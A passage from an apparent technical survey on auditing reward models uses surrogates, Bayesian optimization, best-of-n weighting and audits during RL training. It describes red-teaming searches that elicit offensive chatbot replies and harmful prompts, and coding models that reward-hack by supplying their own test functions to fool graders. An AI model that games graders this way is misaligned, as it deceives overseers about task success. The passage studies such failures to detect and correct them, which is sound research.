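| Method | DICES | DIVE | Jigsaw | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.064 |
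| Surrogate on text embeddings, adaptive rule | 0.178 | 0.117 | 0.048 | 0.125 |
| Surrogate on tuned embeddings, adaptive rule | 0.253 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.099 |
| Surrogate on other models' results, random inputs | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Surrogate on other models' results, adaptive rule | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

With ordinary embeddings, the surrogate did worse than a random sample on three of the four datasets. With other models' results, it did better on all four, and much of that improvement remained when it used randomly chosen inputs. The acquisition rule clearly helped on two datasets and made almost no difference on the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since 1% of a small dataset is only a handful of labels. Still, the results suggest that a good measure of which inputs belong together matters at least as much as a good acquisition rule.

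The company could build such a measure by reusing its pharmacists' labels across several versions of the reward model to learn which answers tend to be misscored together. But the earlier models have to resemble the new one. Huang and colleagues found that dissimilar models could raise the estimation error by up to 100 times, and their method gives no estimate when it has fewer than three similar models.

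*ProEval* also searches for failures by picking the most uncertain inputs among those where μ(x) + βσ(x) reaches the threshold, with β chosen by the auditor. A language model then writes new test questions based on these inputs. On mathematics and general reasoning questions, Huang and colleagues report failure rates about two to five times higher than those of other methods that generate questions with a language model.

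## Bayesian optimization to find the largest errors

Bayesian optimization suits an auditor who only wants to know how bad the worst errors are and doesn't need an accurate map of the small ones. It uses the same kind of surrogate as the mapping methods, but its acquisition rule favours inputs whose error could be larger than any found so far. An auditor uses it to search for the input where the reward model is most wrong, whereas engineers usually use it to find good designs, such as new molecules or better settings for training a machine-learning model.

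### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Check a seed design of perhaps 30 inputs, chosen at random or with a space-filling method.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the errors recorded so far.
3. Calculate the acquisition rule for every candidate and pick the one with the highest value.
4. Obtain a reference label for that input and record its error.
5. Return to step 2, and repeat until the labels run out.

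If none of the seed inputs has a large error, the surrogate makes no high predictions, and the next picks depend almost entirely on its uncertainty. Thirty random answers from the medicines company's traffic would include at least one with the fault that affects 1% of answers only 26% of the time. The company could improve its chances by drawing half of the seed from its long, confident answers. A fifth of these are faulty, so fifteen of them would include at least one faulty answer 96% of the time.

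### Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound

Let g⁺ be the largest error so far. If the auditor checks x, the improvement is g(x) − g⁺ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this quantity under the surrogate's prediction, which is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x):

EI(x) = (μ(x) − g⁺) × Φ(z) + σ(x) × φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − g⁺)/σ(x).

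Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. EI rises with both the predicted error and the uncertainty.

The upper confidence bound is simpler:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).

The auditor chooses β. With β = 0, the rule always picks the point with the highest predicted error. With a very large β, it becomes the largest-variance rule from the previous section.

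### Three candidates

Suppose the company audits pairs of answers, so errors run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The largest error so far is 0.65, and three candidates remain.

| Candidate | μ | σ | Straddle score | EI | UCB with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.002 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.102 | 0.054 | 0.80 |

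For C, z is (0.70 − 0.65)/0.05 = 1, so EI is 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242 = 0.054. The largest-variance rule picks B, the straddle rule picks A, and both EI and UCB pick C.

Under the surrogate, C is already almost certain to be a failure, so labeling it would mainly show how severe the known fault can get. A has a 42% chance of exceeding the threshold, and labeling it would help locate the edge of the fault. B has only a 3.6% chance. Labeling it would probably show that a little-explored kind of answer is fine, but a high error there would reveal a second fault. UCB would switch to B if the company raised β above 3.25, and it would not pick A at any value of β.

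### Getting stuck in one failure region

Expected improvement counts a new failure only if its error exceeds the largest one so far. Suppose marks again run from 0 to 10 and g⁺ is 6, from a long, confident answer with a wrong dose. A similar answer has μ = 6 and σ = 0.5, so its EI is 0.20. A short answer in Polish, unlike anything the pharmacists have checked, has μ = 1 and σ = 2, so its EI is 0.004. The company would pick the similar answer, even though the reward model may also overrate short answers in Polish.

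More labels near the first fault lower σ there, so in principle the search moves on, but in practice this can take far too long. With noisy labels, auditors often set g⁺ to the surrogate's highest prediction among the inputs already checked. At the input with that prediction, μ equals g⁺ and EI is 0.4σ, so σ would have to fall to 0.01 before the Polish answer had the higher EI. If ratings have a noise standard deviation of one point, this would take about 10,000 ratings of a single answer.

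The rule also gives little priority to milder faults that the company has already found. If the surrogate predicted an error of 4 for some group of answers, with σ = 0.5, that group's EI would be only 0.000004, even though an error of 4 is above the threshold of 3.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, measured this kind of collapse on driving and robot systems. Their method predicts failures from a few resource-intensive tests and many that need fewer resources, such as simulations. To promote diversity, an exploration term favours scenarios unlike those already tested, and a clustering step keeps the scenarios within each batch apart. They removed these two parts in turn on a task about detecting vehicles in road images. Coverage in the table is based on the distances between the failures found.

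| Version | Tests with a failure score above 0.5 | Tests with a score above 0.7 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without clustering | 22% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Without the exploration term | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Without either | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Exploration term only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

The version without either part found the most failures, but they were the most alike. An auditor who chose a method by the number of failures it found would therefore pick the wrong one for finding separate faults. The full method also found more severe failures, although differences between 1% and 3% may be due to chance.

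### Spreading the search

A diversity penalty lowers a candidate's value if it resembles failures the auditor has already found. Suppose C resembles a known failure and the company subtracts 0.25 from C's predicted error. C's EI drops almost to zero, so the company picks A instead. Choosing the size of the penalty takes judgment, because a small penalty leaves the search near known failures and a very large one produces a space-filling design.

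Batches need some rule of this kind anyway. If the company sends its pharmacists the 20 answers with the highest EI, they may receive 20 near-copies. *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (2015) prevents this by discounting candidates that lie close to an input already in the batch. If no error anywhere exceeds M and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the maximum cannot lie closer to x than

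r = (M − g(x))/L.

The auditor does not yet know g(x) when assembling the batch, so the method uses the surrogate's prediction. With M = 7 and L = 10, the radius is 0.6 around an answer with an error of 1 but only 0.1 around an answer with an error of 6. The method therefore avoids duplicates in the batch but does little to move the search away from a known fault. The clustering step of Parashar and colleagues suits an audit better. It groups all the candidates with a predicted failure into as many clusters as the batch has places, then takes the candidate nearest the centre of each cluster.

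The third remedy is to restart the search, usually in combination with a trust region, a box around the best input so far that limits where the next picks can be. In TuRBO, a widely used method, the box doubles in width after several improvements in a row and halves after several failures to improve. When the box becomes too small, TuRBO starts again from new random points, though the new search can still lead back to the same fault.

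*Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* (Maus, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROBOT, a method that prevents this with a minimum distance. ROBOT runs several trust regions at once and ranks them. The first can search anywhere, and each of the others must keep its picks at least a distance τ from those of every higher-ranked region. The user can define the distance in any way. For example, the medicines company could count the named factors on which two answers differ and require at least three.

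*Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions* (Perera, Neumann and Neumann, 2025) instead runs the searches one after another, keeping each at least τ away from the solutions found by earlier searches. In a second version, the searches take turns and exchange their best solutions. On standard mathematical test functions with 2 to 20 inputs, both versions performed well against ROBOT, particularly with more inputs. Both split the budget equally, so if the company ran five searches, each would get 40 labels. If there were only two faults, three of the searches would find nothing, although the company would learn something from that too.

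### An early test on a chatbot

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) was an early application of these ideas to language models. Lee, Lee and colleagues looked for user messages that would make a chatbot reply offensively. They mainly tested BlenderBot-3B, a small and now outdated chatbot, and used a classifier to judge its replies. The study did not audit a reward model or use human labels.

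The search starts with a fixed pool of messages. One such pool contained a million messages written by a language model. A pretrained network turns each message into a sentence embedding, and a Gaussian process uses the embedding to predict how offensive the reply will be, on a scale from −1 to 1. A message counts as a failure if its reply scores above 0. The method subtracts a penalty from each prediction, equal to λ times a measure of how much the message's wording overlaps with that of failures already found. It then calculates EI from the penalized predictions, and it adjusts λ during the search to keep the failures diverse.

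Lee and colleagues also changed the value a candidate has to beat by capping past scores at 0, the failure threshold, so a message can have a high EI without being worse than the worst one so far. In the medicines example, the same cap would set g⁺ to 3. The EI of the milder fault, with a predicted error of 4, would rise from 0.000004 to 1.0, compared with 3.0 for the known severe fault. The severe fault would still come first, so the method also needs the diversity term.

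Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of checked inputs. The researchers were working with 20,000 queries to the chatbot, so they fitted the process to a subset of past results, chosen by a farthest-point method, and picked messages in batches.

They tested two versions, one that only picks messages from the pool and one that also replaces some of the words in them. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that produced an offensive reply, for two pools written by language models (Bloom and OPT) and one pool of adversarial conversations.

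| Method | Bloom pool | OPT pool | Adversarial pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0.8% | 4.2% | 25.2% |
| Bayesian optimization, pool only | 10.3% | 11.4% | 50.2% |
| Messages the classifier rates most offensive | 7.8% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Bayesian optimization, pool only, with that rating | 12.4% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Best method that generates new messages | 12.0% | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Bayesian optimization with word changes | 39.1% | 70.8% | 65.2% |

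The version with word changes found over three times as many failures on the Bloom pool as the best competing method, and its failures were more diverse. On the same pool, the pool-only version, which is closer to an audit of logged answers, found about 13 times as many failures as random selection. On the OPT pool, however, sorting the messages by their own offensiveness worked far better than Bayesian optimization on embeddings alone. Adding that offensiveness rating to the embedding gave the best result of any pool-only method.

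Later work has replaced several of these components. Huang and colleagues build the surrogate from other models' results and search for failures rather than a single maximum. Their rule picks the most uncertain input where μ + βσ reaches the threshold. Among the three candidates above, it picks C with β = 0, A with β = 1 and B with β = 2, so the auditor can move from confirming failures to exploring by raising β.

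When this rule picked 100 questions from a fixed pool of general reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of them, compared with 17.3% of randomly picked ones. On mathematics questions, the rates were 30% and 7%. The failures were more alike than those from random picks, with an embedding diversity of about 0.7 instead of 1.0. A language model also wrote new questions on topics chosen by a separate rule, and these had a diversity of 0.94 to 1.0. They exposed far more failures than unguided generation on mathematics, but on general reasoning the failure rate was 26% to 33%, about the same as the 30.3% from unguided generation.

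*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a fixed number of tests to search for failure modes, defined as recurring patterns of failures with a common cause, rather than individual failures. This is closer to what an auditor needs, because 50 versions of one fault usually need only one repair.

### Many dimensions

Researchers long considered Bayesian optimization unsuitable for more than about 20 dimensions. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which simple versions did worse than random search on problems with more than 10 dimensions. Sentence embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

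Much of the trouble came from the length-scale. Two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube have an average squared distance of d/6. With a length-scale of √θ = 0.3, the Gaussian kernel gives the errors at two points that far apart a correlation of 0.16 in one dimension and 0.00000001 in ten. Nearly all unchecked inputs then have almost no correlation with the checked ones, so the surrogate predicts the same error for each. More labels may not correct this. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that if the fitting procedure starts from a length-scale that is too short, small changes to the length-scale hardly affect the fit, so the procedure barely moves it.

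Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, proposed the simple solution of expecting longer length-scales in higher dimensions. If √θ grows in proportion to √d, the correlation at the average squared distance stays at 0.16 for any d. With this change, the standard method clearly outperformed specialized ones on several real-world problems.

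*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, including car design and the control of simulated robots. It found no convincing evidence that more complex surrogates beat a well-implemented Gaussian process with the scaled length-scale. Adding trust regions to the Gaussian process brought no improvement either, though this result applies to searching for one maximum, not several separate faults. The paper also found that some published comparisons had used weak or incorrect versions of the standard method, and that rankings on artificial test functions changed greatly from one function to the next.

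This casts some doubt on older conclusions about Gaussian processes. Parashar and colleagues report that a competing Gaussian-process method got worse by 170 tests on a 384-dimensional driving task, and they attribute this to the surrogate's poor scaling. A better length-scale might have helped, but nobody seems to have tried one on that task.

*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* used an even simpler surrogate, a linear one, which can represent only steady increases and decreases. An ordinary linear surrogate sends the search to the corners of the space, because both its predictions and its uncertainty grow towards the edges. With the inputs mapped onto a sphere, where no point is farther out than another, the linear surrogate matched the best methods on the same six problems with 1,000 evaluations each. It also strongly outperformed the standard method on several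 tasks that represented molecules as learned vectors.

The result is encouraging for text, because embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere. *Predicting from Strings* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also got results comparable to Gaussian process methods by writing optimization problems as text and embedding them. But those were artificial, combinatorial and parameter-tuning problems, so neither result shows that embeddings separate right answers from wrong ones. The medicines company also has only 200 evaluations, rather than 1,000.

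A surrogate that finds maxima well may still predict poorly across the rest of the space. The spherical linear surrogate found maxima as well as a standard Gaussian process did, but its predictions were generally less accurate on evenly spread test points. The two were about equally accurate on the points that the search picked next. Doumont and colleagues suggest that the search stays in a small area, where a linear approximation is good enough. An auditor therefore shouldn't use such a surrogate to conclude that unchecked answers are fine. A search that succeeds by staying local is also especially likely to remain within one fault.

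### Noisy labels

A search for the largest recorded error also finds the largest rating mistakes. Suppose the reward model scores every answer half a point too high, and the pharmacists' marks have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. Every true error is then 0.5, well below the threshold of 3, but the largest of 200 recorded errors would average about 3.2, and at least one would exceed 3 in 71% of audits.

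A mistake can also redirect the search. If someone mislabelled a pair in the three-candidate example and raised g⁺ from 0.65 to 0.95, the EI of C would fall from 0.054 to 0.000000003, and B would become the pick. Setting g⁺ to the surrogate's highest prediction at a checked input reduces this effect, because the prediction also draws on neighbouring labels. (Values this tiny are hard to compare numerically, so recent methods often use LogEI, the logarithm of EI, which ranks the candidates in the same order.)

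Automatic labels are sometimes wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that their classifier may count harmless replies as failures, and suggest raising the threshold or adding human judgments. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write new questions and answer them. They checked 80 of the questions by hand and found that 90% of Gemini's answers were correct. On five of the eight questions Gemini got wrong, the model under test had given the same wrong answer, so the method missed those failures.

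### When the error doesn't fit the kernel

The theoretical guarantees for UCB concern regret, the difference between the largest error anywhere and the error at the input the auditor picked. They assume g belongs to the class of functions the kernel can describe and that the roughness of g has a known limit. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) explain in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that, under these assumptions and with a suitable β, the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) contains g(x) at all inputs and all steps with high probability. The average regret tends to zero as the number of labels grows.

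Bogunovic and Krause suppose that g differs from the closest function in the class by up to ε. The usual confidence intervals are then no longer valid, so the search may rule out the region that contains the largest error. They prove that, whatever method is used, the total regret over T labels can be on the order of εT. The average regret can therefore stay on the order of ε however many labels the auditor collects.

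Their first remedy widens the intervals. At step t, the rule picks the input with the highest value of

μ(x) + (β + ε√t/√λ) × σ(x),

where λ is the variance of the rating noise if the kernel has the right scale.

The medicines fault shows how large the extra term can get. Suppose the error jumps from 0.5 to 6 as soon as the dose is wrong. The usual kernels describe only continuous functions, and any continuous function must be off by at least half of this 5.5-point jump somewhere, so ε is at least 2.75. With a noise of one point, the extra term at the 200th label is 2.75 × √200 = 39, compared with a typical β of about 2. The uncertainty then outweighs the predicted error almost completely, and the rule spreads its picks much as a space-filling design would.

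The company can remove this jump by making correctness a separate factor with two levels, right and wrong, so that the surrogate doesn't have to connect them smoothly. It can't do this for a jump it doesn't know about. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm doesn't require the auditor to know ε. In each phase, it picks the inputs whose values are most uncertain and eliminates candidates that no longer seem able to be the maximum, so it also begins by spreading its labels widely.

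## Sampling guided by the reward model's own score

The medicines company can score its whole log before a pharmacist checks any answers. The scores show which answers selection and training will favour, though not which answers are wrong. If the company sends customers the highest-scoring of several answers, errors in top-scoring answers will reach far more people than errors in middling ones. A score-guided design therefore uses more of its labels on high-scoring answers.

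### What best-of-n does to errors

Suppose the assistant writes n independent answers to one question and the company keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be an answer's score percentile, from 0 to 1, among all the answers the assistant might give to that question. (Comparing only answers to the same question also removes the arbitrary offsets between prompts.) A single random answer is equally likely to have any percentile, so it falls below u with probability u. The winner falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

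kₙ(u) = n × uⁿ⁻¹.

Ordinary sampling has a density of 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies an answer's chance of reaching a customer by kₙ(u). With n = 100, this factor is 100 at u = 1, 37 at u = 0.99 and 0.003 at u = 0.9.

The share of best-of-n winners that come from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-100. If the company chose 500 answers uniformly for labeling, about five would come from that top 1%. With best-of-100, those five would have to represent most of what its customers see.

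Now suppose that long, confident, wrong answers make up 1% of what the assistant writes and receive the top 1% of scores. A customer who gets one random answer gets one of these 1% of the time, and the average error is 0.555, as before. With best-of-100, the customer gets one 63% of the time, and the average error rises to 4.0.

In reward over-optimization, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality declines predictably once optimization has moved a policy far enough from its starting point. In an extreme case, Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) that unreadable text can outscore good answers even on a top-ranked reward model.

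A higher average can also hide lower accuracy on individual prompts. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) examined large public collections of answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks. A mathematics answer's score was how often the same final answer appeared among other attempts, and a program's score was the share of 100 automatically generated tests it passed. Neither score came from a learned reward model. On 127 mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 76.8% of the time with one attempt and 88.2% with best-of-4,096, but its accuracy fell by more than a percentage point on 14 problems, and by 48 points on the worst one. On 164 programming tasks, best-of-100 raised accuracy from 53.6% to 71.5% but lowered it by more than a point on ten tasks, in one case by 72 points. A 70-billion-parameter model had such losses on only three problems and four tasks.

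Accuracy at a small n is a poor guide to accuracy at a large one. For the 8-billion-parameter model's programs, Fitas constructed patterns of errors that matched the average accuracy at every n from 1 to 8. Across these patterns, best-of-100 accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 99.2%. Matching every average up to n = 20 narrowed the range to between 69.0% and 73.7%, but only if the auditor knew those averages exactly. Allowing for the small number of tasks widened it to between 10.2% and 99.9%. These extremes are possible rather than likely, but because averages leave such wide ranges open, an auditor should also record the score rank and label of each checked answer.

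### One set of labels for many values of n

If the company has already settled on best-of-100, it can simply label answers that would win. Usually, though, it will want to compare several values of n before choosing one, and labels on the winners of best-of-100 say little about best-of-4. Fitas's envelope design covers every n up to some limit N. It gives each percentile the largest weight that any of those values of n would give it:

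q(u) = (largest value of n × uⁿ⁻¹ for n from 1 to N) / C.

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is 2.69 for N = 100. The largest weight comes from n = 1 in the bottom half of the scores and from n = 100 in the top 1%. The table shows where 500 labels would fall on average.

| Score percentile | Uniform design | Winners of best-of-100 | Envelope design, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
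| Below 0.5 | 250 | 0 | 93 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 200 | 0 | 128 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 45 | 183 | 161 |
| Above 0.99 | 5 | 317 | 118 |

To estimate the accuracy of best-of-n from these labels, the auditor has to correct for the uneven sampling. Let yᵢ be 1 if the i-th checked answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let T be the number of labels. The estimate is

1/2 + (1/T) × Σ [kₙ(uᵢ)/q(uᵢ)] × (yᵢ − 1/2).

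The same labels work for every n, and only the weights kₙ(uᵢ)/q(uᵢ) change. An answer at u = 0.995 has a weight of 2.69 in the estimate for best-of-100, 0.42 for best-of-10 and 0.04 for a single random answer.

No weight in the envelope design can exceed C. With uniform labels, the weights for best-of-100 go up to 100, so a few labels near the top dominate the estimate. For 500 labels and any n up to 100, the standard error is at most 0.037 with the envelope design but can reach 0.159 with uniform labels.

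The design requires each answer's percentile, which the auditor can learn by scoring many answers to the same question. Fitas also gives a version that doesn't need percentiles. The assistant writes 100 answers one after another, and the pharmacist checks an answer only if its score beats every earlier score. These labels show whether the highest-scoring of the first n answers is right, for every n from 1 to 100. The k-th answer has the highest score so far with probability 1/k, so a sequence needs 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2 labels on average. The company's 200 labels would cover about 38 such sequences. In Fitas's test, this version was less precise than the designs that used a fully scored pool.

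### How the costs grow with n

To collect labels with the envelope design, the auditor generates and scores candidates one at a time and keeps each with probability proportional to q(u). For N = 100, this keeps about one candidate in 37. Keeping the typical error at or below 0.05 for every n up to 100 requires about 270 labels and 10,000 scored candidates. Raising N to 10,000 increases the number of labels to only about 440, but the number of candidates rises to a million.

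Fitas proves that no other design can avoid this growth. With T labels and M scored candidates, the best achievable squared error is proportional to

(1 + log N)/T + N/M,

up to a maximum for very small budgets. The number of labels therefore has to grow with log N and the number of candidates with N, even if the auditor uses each result to choose the next answer to check.

The log N term arises because best-of-n picks its winners from different parts of the score range as n changes. Best-of-16 mostly picks from the top few percent, and best-of-256 mostly from the top 1%. If errors can follow any pattern, labels from one part can't be used to estimate errors in another, so each part needs its own labels. The number of separate parts increases by one each time n grows by a constant factor.

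The N/M term comes from rare answers with the highest scores. A fault confined to the top 1/N of scores affects about 63% of best-of-N winners, but only one candidate in N has it. Even with unlimited labels, the auditor has to generate enough candidates for the fault to appear.

The theorem about adaptive designs covers the worst case over all possible patterns of errors, so it shows only that an adaptive audit isn't guaranteed to need fewer labels. It might still need fewer if errors change gradually with the score, because a surrogate could then use labels from one part of the range to predict the errors in another.

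### The test on generated programs

Fitas compared five designs on 82 programming tasks for each of the two language models, with 100 programs per task. Each design selected 500 programs to label based only on their scores. Fitas then estimated the accuracy of best-of-n for every n from 1 to 100, recorded the largest of the 100 errors, and repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times. The table gives the 95th percentile of that largest error, meaning that the largest error was at or below this figure in 95% of the repetitions.

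| Design | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| 80% from the top 5% of scores, 20% uniform | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| 80% winners of best-of-100, 20% uniform | 0.078 | 0.056 |
| Envelope | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Lowest worst-case variance | 0.060 | 0.048 |

The envelope design reduced the error by 58% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Simply taking most labels from the top 5% achieves much of this gain. In a separate test, Fitas estimated only the accuracy of best-of-100 and took every label from the top 5%. The error fell from 0.180 to 0.049 for the smaller model and from 0.076 to 0.035 for the larger one. An auditor who knows n in advance therefore doesn't need the envelope.

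The theory makes several assumptions:

- The candidates are independent draws from an assistant that doesn't change.
- The scoring function doesn't change either.
- The auditor knows the score percentiles.
- Every label is either right or wrong, with no mistakes by the judge.

Best-of-n with a fixed assistant can satisfy the first two conditions, but reinforcement learning violates the first by changing the assistant. The last is doubtful for pharmacists' marks. A labeling mistake at the top of the range affects the best-of-100 estimate more than one lower down, so second opinions are most useful there. The test reused existing programs whose scores came from generated tests, so the size of the gain may differ for a learned reward model.

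The design serves the first of the three audit goals, estimating averages, but over selected answers instead of ordinary traffic. It also helps find faults in high-scoring answers. If answers with the medicines fault make up the top 1% of scores, 200 labels under the envelope design would include about 47 faulty answers, compared with two under a uniform design.

### Auditing during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes at every step, so the auditor has to keep choosing new responses to check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied this for language models that learn to program. The objective they audited was a weak automatic test rather than a learned reward model. They call a response a hack if it passes this test without solving the task, for example by supplying its own test function for the grader to run. A stronger test could recognize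 hacks, but the researchers limited themselves to running it on some of the responses that passed the weak one.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If k of the K responses in a group pass the weak test and the rest fail, the advantage of a passing response is

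√((K − 1)(K − k)/(K × k)).

In a group of 16, this is 3.75 for a response that passes alone, 0.97 when eight pass, and 0.25 when 15 pass. Training therefore reinforces a hack 15 times as strongly when it passes alone as when 14 other responses also pass. Li and colleagues propose sorting the groups by their number of passes and applying the strong test to every passing response, starting with the groups that have the fewest, until the budget is used up. The budget is a fixed share of all the passing responses.

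Li and colleagues also changed the reward for a hack once the strong test had caught it. In their LeetCode programming experiment, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, each hack earns 3.5 before the audit, which is 2.25 above the group's average of 1.25. If the caught hacks got the ordinary 0.5, all 16 rewards would be equal and the group would provide no training signal. Li and colleagues gave them −2.5 instead, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. The average then becomes −0.25 and each hack is 2.25 below it, so training discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

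The LeetCode runs lasted 40 steps and started from a model that hacked in 24.2% of its responses. All the audits in the table used the same penalty and could check 33% of the passing responses. The ranges cover three runs, but there was only one run without audits.

| Which passing responses got the strong test | Hacks in the last ten steps | Average number of strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 0 |
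| Random single responses | 45.6% to 55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Random whole groups | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,575 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.0% to 0.2% | 1,353 |

The third rule used about half as many strong tests because its budget shrank as the hacks disappeared. In one run on a second task, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown-Code, the final hack rate was 0.08% with the fewest-passes rule and 50.1% with random groups.

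The difference in hacks caught was much smaller. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the strong tests caught a hack under the fewest-passes rule, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. Counting only the hacks caught would have shown a modest advantage for the rule but not its effect on training.

Choosing which responses to audit was not enough by itself to prevent hacking. In single runs, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left hacking at 46.4% when caught hacks got the ordinary failing reward, no better than the 42.5% for eight random groups. When caught hacks got the penalty instead, the same choice reduced hacking to 0.04%. The result also depended on the audit budget. Hacking stayed at 40% and 45% in two runs when the audits could check only 10% of the passing responses, but fell below 0.3% in both when they could check 20%.

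Some of the alternatives they tested were unbiased: on average, they gave the same correction as a full audit. In Countdown-Code, two of these methods also reduced hacking, but the resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the fewest-passes rule. A full audit with the same penalty produced accuracy within about two points of the rule's, so Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the partial audits. An unbiased design is therefore good for estimating an average error but may not be the best for correcting a policy during training.

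The experiments used small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and hacking had already begun when the audits started. The strong test was cheap and reliable, unlike a pharmacist's review. The rule would also need to change for a learned reward model, which gives graded scores rather than passes. The natural version, which nobody seems to have tested, would check answers that score far above the others to the same question, since training reinforces those most.

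### Generating inputs with the score

All these designs choose among answers the assistant has already written. An auditor can also use the reward model's score to create new answers, which may reveal a fault before training reaches it.

An early example is ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which Reddy and colleagues introduced for simulated control tasks in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). According to a description in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), ReQueST learns a model of the environment from random movements and trains an ensemble, meaning several reward models at once. It then generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to label, so the agent doesn't have to do anything dangerous for the person to judge it. Four criteria guide the generation:

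- a high predicted reward
- a low predicted reward
- disagreement among the reward models in the ensemble
- novelty, meaning distance from behaviour that the person has already labeled

These criteria would find different faults in the medicines example. A search for high scores would find the long, confident, wrong answers, and a search for low scores could find good answers that the reward model underrates. Sampling where the ensemble disagrees would probably miss the main fault, because every model in the ensemble would learn the same preference for long, confident answers from the same hurried annotators. Sampling for novelty is close to farthest-point selection and doesn't depend on the score. Unlike expected improvement, none of the four criteria looks directly for a large audit error.

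*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies the idea to text with a method called REFORM, which looks for errors in both directions. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step it considers the five most likely next tokens and picks one that keeps the score low, with some preference for likely tokens so that the text stays readable. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts with a policy trained to write bad answers and steers the score upwards. The steering is only approximate because the reward model has to score unfinished answers during the search but was trained to score complete ones.

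A new version of a good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad answer to the same prompt, and a new version of a bad answer counts as one if it scores above the original good answer. Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with a method in which a language model rewrites answers according to a list of attributes, using 512 test examples from each of two datasets about harmful requests. REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than either alternative. The other methods also found overrated bad answers, and REFORM's coverage of these was incomplete. Considering ten or more tokens at each step found more of these errors but made the text less readable.

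Two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether the new answers were still good or bad, but they judged only harmfulness, which can miss other flaws. For example, REFORM produced a rambling refusal full of spelling mistakes to a question about what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The refusal scored −3.56, while the original bad answer, which suggested cat litter and vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction, scored 0.73. The refusal is harmless, but many people would call it a poor answer, so some of its low score is probably deserved. An auditor should therefore have people label the generated answers before counting them as errors.

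Pathmanathan and Huang then generated such answers for 5% of the training examples and retrained the reward model with the failures included. They report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Robustness did not improve for every kind of edit, and the models became slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

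*ARES* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) varies the prompts as well. Its method resembles a design with named factors, because a language model writes each prompt from a combination of a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. The language model also writes a harmful response and a safe one. ARES checks whether the reward model scores the harmful response above the safe one, and separately whether the policy gives a harmful response. The worst case is when the policy gives a harmful response and the reward model scores it highly, because then nothing in training would correct it.

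ARES spends its first 500 rounds sampling the components uniformly. After that, it chooses components according to weights, and each success raises the weights of the components involved. The new weight is

w × (1 + 0.2 × judge/5 + 0.2 × min(score/40, 1)), up to a maximum of 0.15,

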